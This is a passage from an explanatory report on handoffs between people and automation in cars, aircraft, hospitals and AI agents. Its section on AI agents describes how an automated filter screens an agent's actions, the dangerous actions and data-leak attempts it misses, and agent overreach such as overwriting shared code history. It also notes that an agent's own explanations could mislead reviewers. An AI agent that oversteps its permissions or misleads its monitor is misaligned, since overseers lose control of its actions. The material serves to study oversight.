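A staged takeover request gives the driver a mild warning first and an urgent one later. UN Regulation 157 requires the car to intensify an unanswered request within four seconds and add a physical cue, such as a vibration. Other designs add a pre-alert well before the request, so the driver can finish a sentence, put the phone down and start watching the traffic. In the simulator study *Priming Drivers before Handover in Semi-Autonomous Cars* (van der Heiden, Iqbal and Janssen, 2017), drivers who heard pre-alerts stopped their other task and looked at the road earlier than drivers who heard only a final warning.

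Pre-alerts should help drivers work out what is happening, which is the slow part of a takeover. They require information about the problem well in advance, such as map data showing roadworks, so they don't help with silent failures. They also create more false alarms, because some problems clear up before the car reaches them, and drivers who have repeatedly put down their phones for nothing may stop responding.

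Shared steering can help with silent failures, because the driver never stops steering. In the experiment by George and colleagues, drivers stayed farther from the undetected motorcyclist when steering was shared. In the version without sharing, a light push of 0.2 newton-metres gave the driver full control. If the driver relaxed for more than a second, the automation gradually took the steering back. A driver who avoided the motorcyclist and then loosened their grip could return control to the system that had just steered towards the motorcyclist.

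Drivers can also come into conflict with a car that shares the steering. The more strongly the car steered against them, the less drivers felt it understood them, and many disliked the resistance. Subtle guidance in the direction they already wanted to go made them feel more in control. Weaker resistance makes the car easier to override but less effective at keeping a drifting driver in the lane.

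A mild form of shared control is already common. IIHS wants lane centring to stay on when a driver makes small steering adjustments, because a system that switches off each time discourages drivers from steering at all. Eleven of the 14 rated systems did this well, but General Motors' Super Cruise and the two Tesla systems switched off.

### Wrong advice: uncertainty, explanations and deciding first

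One way to prevent automation bias is to show how confident the machine is. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes the aim for clinical tools as matching users' trust to the technology's reliability. Suppose a program misreads 50 of 1,000 scans. It marks 200 scans as uncertain, including 42 of the ones it misread. A radiologist who concentrates on those 200 will see 84 percent of the errors by examining a fifth of the scans. The other eight errors become harder to catch, because the program has marked those scans as safe.

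The benefit depends on whether the program reports low confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong, and on whether the person has knowledge the program lacks. In an experiment by Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020), people predicting strangers' incomes adjusted their trust sensibly when they saw an AI's confidence, but their final decisions were no more accurate. The trial that put traffic-light colours beside ChatGPT's recommendations had more encouraging results.

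Another approach is to withhold the machine's answer until the person has made a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people to choose ingredient substitutions that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. These participants followed wrong advice less often than those who saw the AI's answer and explanation immediately. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than those who don't.

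Deciding first can also take more time. If it adds 15 seconds to each case, a doctor with 100 cases a day loses 25 minutes. But when Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool in *Who Goes First?* (2022), recording a provisional answer first did not make the radiologists slower overall.

More worryingly, they also found that radiologists who had committed to an answer agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. The trainee and the more accurate program in the earlier example disagreed on 230 scans, and the program was right on 190 of them. If deciding first made her keep her own answer in a random tenth of those cases, she would avoid four of the program's errors but reject 19 of its correct answers. Deciding first makes most sense when the person is about as accurate as the machine, or when following wrong advice is much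 worse than rejecting good advice.

Explanations help mainly when they make the answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. Unlike a route drawn through a maze, a fluent paragraph about a diagnosis often doesn't make the answer much easier to check. The 2026 re-analysis by Berger and colleagues suggested that feedback on the correct answers may also matter.

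### AI agents: fewer approvals that matter more

Asking people to approve every command gives them too many trivial decisions, and Anthropic's testers reviewed these prompts badly. People could instead review a plan before the agent starts, since users are more willing to reject plans than single commands. But the agent may not follow an approved plan, so something still has to check its actions.

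In Claude Code's auto mode, software does most of this checking. Anthropic describes a system that sorts actions by how much harm they could do.

| Situation | What happens |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching files | The action goes ahead |
| Editing files inside the project | The action goes ahead, since version control lets the user review the change |
| Other actions, such as most commands and web requests | A fast AI filter checks the action, and a slower one re-examines anything it flags |
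| A blocked action | The agent looks for a safer way to continue |
| Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session | The agent stops and asks a person |

In a test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and adding the slower filter reduced this to 0.4 percent. The full system missed 17 percent of 52 real dangerous actions, though with so few cases the true rate could easily be from 9 to 30 percent. The full system also missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

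Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the system blocks about eight of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person reviewing the 48 blocked actions would have far less to read than someone approving all 10,000, and about one in six of the actions they reviewed would be dangerous.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had approved. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not clearly agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. More capable models may not solve this completely, because the user's instruction is ambiguous.

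The filter's input also excludes the agent's own explanations and the results returned by the agent's tools. Anthropic removed both so that neither could lead the filter to a bad decision, and found that including them made it worse at catching overreach. This was a test of software, but the same explanations could presumably mislead human reviewers.

Anthropic says that the system should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and some users make similar exceptions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when an agent works on live systems. Engineers at Nuro and Garner Health keep control of messages to other people. Nuro's engineers also prohibit the most dangerous commands, so blocking those doesn't depend on the filter. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional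 article, so their satisfaction is weak evidence, but their exceptions are informative. They cover actions that are hard to undo, such as messaging a colleague or deleting a database.

According to Vorwerck, the agent works nine times longer between interruptions when screening is automated. A person called in after several hours has more to catch up on. The approval request may deserve more thought than the old prompts did, but the person may no longer know enough about the work to judge it.

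### Lost context: structured handover notes

Hospitals have studied handovers extensively because doctors change shifts every day. I-PASS, a standard format for these handovers, stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats the main points back, which can expose a misunderstanding while the outgoing doctor is still there to correct it.

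*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014) reports on nine hospitals that adopted I-PASS along with training, observation and a publicity campaign. Researchers reviewed 10,740 admissions.

| Per 100 admissions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 | −23% |
| Preventable harm from care | 4.7 | 3.3 | −30% |
| Harm that was not preventable | 3.0 | 2.8 | Not significant |

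Handovers took 2.4 minutes per patient before and 2.5 after, so the improvement took almost no extra time during the shift. The stable rate of unpreventable harm suggests that the later patients weren't simply healthier. The physicians who classified each incident did not know which period it came from, although the nurses who collected the reports did.

The study had no control group, and because the hospitals introduced all the changes together, nobody can say how much the format itself contributed. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. At one of them the rate fell from 54.0 to 29.8, and without that hospital the overall reduction would have been about 17 percent.

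Later research supports the main result, with some reservations. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) describes a study of 32 hospitals in which reported handover-related harm fell by nearly half. Starmer, Spector and O'Toole (2022), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, report that the share of spoken handovers with all five elements rose from 20 to 66 percent. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, found that notes were better for 18 months, but outcomes such as readmissions did not change significantly. Those outcomes have many causes besides handovers, so a modest benefit would be hard to detect.

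According to *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, the most obvious difficulty is getting people to follow the handoff format. The paper cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73 to 96 percent.

### Handover notes written with AI

When software records part of a task, a handover note can combine that record with what the person remembers. Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, tested this with 13 students. Each spent ten minutes fetching medicine and carrying messages for five patients in a video game, with a two-minute memory task in the middle. They then had five minutes to write a note for whoever would continue. The game logged movements and deliveries but not conversations, so neither the log nor the student had all the information.

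The structured method turned the log and the student's note into separate lists of facts, matched them, marked contradictions and removed outdated ones. A language model then wrote the handover from the resulting facts. For comparison, the same model also wrote a handover directly from the log and the note. The researchers estimated how much searching each handover would save the next player, and how much effort the player would waste because of its false statements.

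By this estimate, the structured handovers saved a median of 549 units of searching, compared with 159 for the students' own notes. The structured handovers saved about as much searching as the direct ones but contained much less misinformation, with a median of 46 units against 180. The next table combines the remaining searching with three times the misinformation, so lower is better.

| Handover | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.6-terra |
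|---|---|---|
| Log and note, structured method | 370 | 233 |
| Log and note, given directly to the model | 773 | 203 |
| Log only, structured method | 275 | – |
| Student's own note, no model | 1,151 | – |

The structured method had a large advantage with the older model and none with the newer one, which could reconcile the two sources by itself. A list of contradictions may still be useful because a person can inspect it, though the finished handovers did not show readers which facts were in dispute.

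With the older model, the log alone also scored better than the log and note together. The students' notes added useful facts but also mistakes that could not be detected from the log, and the index gives misinformation triple weight. The researchers chose that weight by judgement, and a different one could change this ranking. The index also excludes strategy, such as advice to deal with one patient at a time, which made up about a third of the students' notes. Nobody continued the game from any of these handovers, so their effect on a real successor is unknown.

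*Handoff Debt* (2026) tested AI coding agents that took over unfinished work. Agents that received notes along with the code took 20 to 46 percent fewer steps than agents that received only the code, and the share of tasks they solved was 1 to 11 percentage points higher. Structured notes were no better overall than ordinary summaries. For capable AI models, a record of what the predecessor did may matter more than its format. People who are tired or in a hurry may benefit more from a fixed format because it reminds them what to include.

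### How strong the evidence is

These ratings are a judgement based on the studies and accidents above.

| Failure | Measure | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed disconnection | Alarm that continues until someone responds | Moderate, mostly from accidents |
| Unnoticed mode change | Display of current and next modes | Weak for text alone, better with touch cues in simulators |
| Inattention | Driver monitoring and alerts | Moderate for quick responses, weak for lasting attention or fewer crashes |
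| Late takeover | Pre-alerts and staged requests | Moderate, from simulators |
| Late takeover | Shared steering | Weak to moderate, from small simulator studies |
| Wrong advice | Showing uncertainty | Mixed |
| Wrong advice | Deciding before seeing the answer | Moderate for less reliance, mixed for accuracy |
| Wrong advice | Explanations | Mixed, best where they make checking easy |
| Careless approval | Reviewing plans before actions | Weak, from rejection rates |
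| Careless approval | Automated screening, with people for high-stakes changes | Moderate, from the developer's own tests |
| Harmful agent actions | Enforced limits and reversible actions | Strong reasoning, little measurement |
| Lost context between clinicians | I-PASS | Fairly strong, though without control groups |
| Lost context between people and AI | Structured handover notes | Weak, with no human recipient tested |

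## Finding handoff hazards before use: analysis, training and rules

Better alarms, displays and handover notes only help if a designer knows which handoff is likely to fail, and testing each part separately often won't reveal this. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes car ferries in Washington state that came to a standstill because rental cars could not be driven off, even though the ferries and the cars' anti-theft devices all worked as designed. The rental company had fitted the devices to disable any car that moved with its engine stopped, and the ferries' motion triggered them.

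Leveson and Thomas describe a 2012 landing in Moscow that involved a handoff. A Tupolev touched down so softly in a crosswind that its weight-on-wheels switches did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft on the ground, would not deploy. The pilots assumed they had deployed as usual and applied high engine power to stop sooner. This pushed the aircraft forward, and it hit a highway embankment. The switches, the reversers and the pilots could each have passed a separate test.

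Testing parts separately is reliable only if each part behaves the same alone as it does in the whole system. This is especially doubtful for people. A volunteer testing an alarm in a quiet room is waiting for it to sound, unlike a pilot trying to fix a light bulb.

### Four questions about every command

Nancy Leveson developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find hazards that can arise even when no part has failed. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could cause them, then draws the system as control loops, with commands going one way and information coming back. For each command, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if the controller

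- does not give it,
- gives it when it is wrong to do so,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or keeps it up too long.

A controller can be a person or a program, and the questions are the same for both.

The driverless car that sends a remote agent a question about a school bus is a small example. The agent receives video from the car and can send back permission to pass. The loss to prevent is an injured child, and the hazardous condition is a car passing a bus with its signals on.

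| Permission to pass | What could happen |
|---|---|
| Not given | The car blocks the lane, or passes children if its designers let it go after a long enough wait |
| Wrongly given | The signals are on, and the car passes children |
| Given too early | The agent answers just before the bus driver switches the signals on |
| Stopped too soon | The permission ends while the car is beside the bus, and it stops where children may be crossing |
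| Kept up too long | A cyclist delays the car, which then acts on an old permission after the signals have come on |

The analyst then asks why a careful agent might do any of this. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists three reasons that are common among human controllers: poor feedback, a wrong idea of what the system is doing, and faulty instructions or information. Here, the video might be too dark to show the lights, passing cars might lead the agent to think the signals are off, or the agent might face a double question, as in Austin. The analyst draws three design requirements from these causes.

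1. The car must stay stopped unless the agent confirms seeing the lights off and the stop arms folded. "I can't tell" must be one of the possible answers.
2. The permission must lapse if the car has not begun to pass within a few seconds, or if it detects a change in the bus's signals before then.
3. The car must never treat silence as permission, and an unanswered request must go to another agent after a set time.

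The first requirement addresses the wrong answer in Austin, though requirements are easy to derive after an incident. The second would make cars send requests more often, which could lengthen the queue in a blackout, so an analyst would also have to examine staffing.

Leveson and Thomas say that the four questions cover every way a command can be unsafe, but an analyst still has to think of the circumstances, such as the cyclist. Analysts using STPA also consider the worst case without estimating how likely it is, so the method can't show which hazard will hurt the most people. The state-machine checks described earlier are more exhaustive, but only for behaviour that someone has already modelled.

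### How STPA compares with older methods

Two older methods are failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list how each component could fail and trace the consequences, and fault tree analysis, in which they start from an accident and work back to its causes. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students apply all three methods to software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance.

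| Method | Share of all reported safety requirements | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA produced about a third more requirements than FMEA but took about a quarter more time. However, the students worked in groups of seven, so each row is based on only three group reports. The shares in the second column add up to 100 percent, which suggests that they only compare the lengths of the lists. A group that split one requirement into two would have scored higher, and the number of requirements that no group found is unknown.

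Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) found less difference in a case study, *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, which applied both methods to a car's collision-avoidance system. STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA identified 21, eight of which STPA had missed. This conflicts with Leveson and Thomas's claim that in every comparison STPA has found everything the older methods found. Their claim that STPA takes much less time also conflicts with the student experiment, although the students were beginners.

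Neither method identified a hazard involving human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest this was because the system needs little human input, but the system warns the driver first and brakes only if the driver does not respond. The STPA rated a missing warning as negligible because the automatic brakes would prevent the crash if everything else worked. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts not to rely on safeguards in this way, and in both BlueCruise crashes the automatic brakes did not activate. Analysts can therefore overlook handoff hazards even when they use a method that can cover them.

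STPA's results are also not very repeatable. When researchers had people repeat an analysis, the two sets of results agreed only weakly to moderately. In *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, Thomas and Leveson propose a more structured last step, in which analysts start with a few broad scenarios and add detail only where they have not found a solution. For now, using STPA alongside an older method seems sensible, since each found hazards the other missed.

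### Training for failures nobody announces

No analysis will find every hazard, so operators also need practice with failures they don't expect. Airline training has often been predictable. In a 2013 simulator study, Casner and colleagues found that airline pilots responded well to emergencies such as stalls and engine failures when these occurred as in training. When the same emergencies came as a surprise, the pilots' responses were less appropriate and varied much more.

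Varied, unannounced drills may help. In a 2018 simulator study by Annemarie Landman and colleagues, pilots who had practised with unpredictable scenarios coped better with a new surprise than pilots who had practised with predictable ones. The groups were small, and success in a simulator does not establish how long the benefit lasts in service.

Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings, both relevant to Air France Flight 447. The FAA has also encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights. This is worthwhile, but steering by hand while the computer still plans the route would not exercise navigation and diagnosis, the skills that were weaker in the 747 experiment.

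The life-support experiment is still the best evidence that seeing failures reduces complacency. Seeing failures worked better than a warning, but the study was short and the participants were students.

Some airports apply the same idea during real screening. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, then tells the screener the image was a test. Companies could do the same with the prompts that ask people to approve an AI agent's commands. If one command in 2,000 is dangerous, someone who reviews 100 a day will see a dangerous one about every 20 working days. Adding one harmless fake a day would give that person about 21 chances to practise in the same period, with immediate feedback. This would help only if the fakes were so similar to real dangers that people didn't just learn to recognise the tests.

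### Aircraft: realistic pilot response times

After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an existing airliner must now assess how failures would affect the whole aircraft, allowing for realistic pilot response times. The manufacturer must also give the FAA the data and assumptions behind that assessment, and disclose any system, such as MCAS, that can change the flight path without a command from the crew.

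The Act does not define "realistic" in seconds, so the FAA still has to judge case by case how slow a crew response each design should allow for.

Congress also barred the FAA from approving new airliners after 2022 unless their alerting systems help crews decide which problem to deal with first. It later exempted the two 737 MAX versions that were still awaiting approval, on condition that Boeing add other safety features.

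### Cars: responsibility stays with the driver

UN Regulation 171, which entered into force on 22 September 2024, sets approval rules for Level 2 driver assistance, as Regulation 157 does for Level 3 (UNECE, *UN Regulation No 171*, 2024). The suppliers' association CLEPA explains that the driver remains fully responsible for monitoring the surroundings and the system. The car must check that the driver is engaged, give stronger warnings if not, and stop if the driver never responds.

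Regulators are considering letting Level 2 cars do more. An April 2026 proposal covers manoeuvres that the car starts by itself away from highways, along with stricter driver monitoring (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R171*, 2026). Another would allow cars not to ask drivers to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Norway's representative welcomed the stricter monitoring but worried that such extensions could make driver assistance too similar to automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The evidence on complacency supports this concern, because drivers would have less to do but would still be fully responsible.

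The debate matters now in the EU, where member states may vote on Tesla's supervised driving system as early as 15 December 2026, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). The United States has no comparable approval rule for Level 2 systems.

### AI: the duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in deciding who receives public benefits. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias.

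These duties do not apply yet. Legislators postponed them in June 2026 because the necessary standards were not ready, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery.

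Critics doubt that the duty will achieve much. Wilson and colleagues quote the legal and technology scholar Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that such policies rest on an unsupported assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He warned that they let agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid accountability for the harm. For example, a company could give an employee a stop button and 300 decisions to review in an eight-hour day. The employee would have 96 seconds for each, too little to read a complicated file, but the company's records would show that a person had approved every decision.

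Defenders can reply that this would not meet the Act's standard, because Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act also requires risk management, testing and record-keeping, so it does not rely on the overseer alone. And if nobody can overrule the system, a person it has wrongly rejected may have nobody to appeal to.

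The reply is persuasive about what the law says, but the outcome depends on what regulators accept as proof. Making people aware of automation bias is a weak measure by itself. In Skitka's second experiment, it reduced only one of the two kinds of error. A regulator could ask for better evidence, such as how many planted errors overseers catch at their normal pace of work. Green similarly proposes that agencies should have to show that oversight works before they rely on it.

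### Learning from incidents, and what goes unrecorded

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system that helps aviation learn from mistakes that hurt nobody. US pilots, controllers and mechanics can use it to report safety problems. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. A crew that selected the wrong mode and caught it in time therefore has a reason to report it.

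The main US scheme for automated cars relies on crash reports. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes in which driving automation was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The reports miss cases where the driver took over in time to avoid a crash, as well as crashes the manufacturer never heard about.

In April 2026 letters, the NTSB (2026) specified what Level 2 cars should record: whether the automation was available, when it was on or would not switch on, what alerts the driver received, and any faults. Investigators could then tell whether a driver ignored a warning or never received one. The NTSB had asked for similar records in 2017 and has now closed those requests, marking the response unacceptable.

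One of the 2017 requests also covered the number of miles driven with the automation on. The recommendations that replaced it do not mention mileage. Even if NHTSA adopts all of them, it will know much more about each crash but still lack the mileage data it needs to calculate a crash rate.

New UN rules for driverless vehicles, adopted on 24 June 2026, will take effect in January 2027 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). They require manufacturers to monitor and report how their vehicles perform in service and to store data from the driving system (Xinhua, *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role*, 2026). If national regulators also asked for the number of requests for remote help, they would get the figure that all seven companies refused to give Senator Markey.
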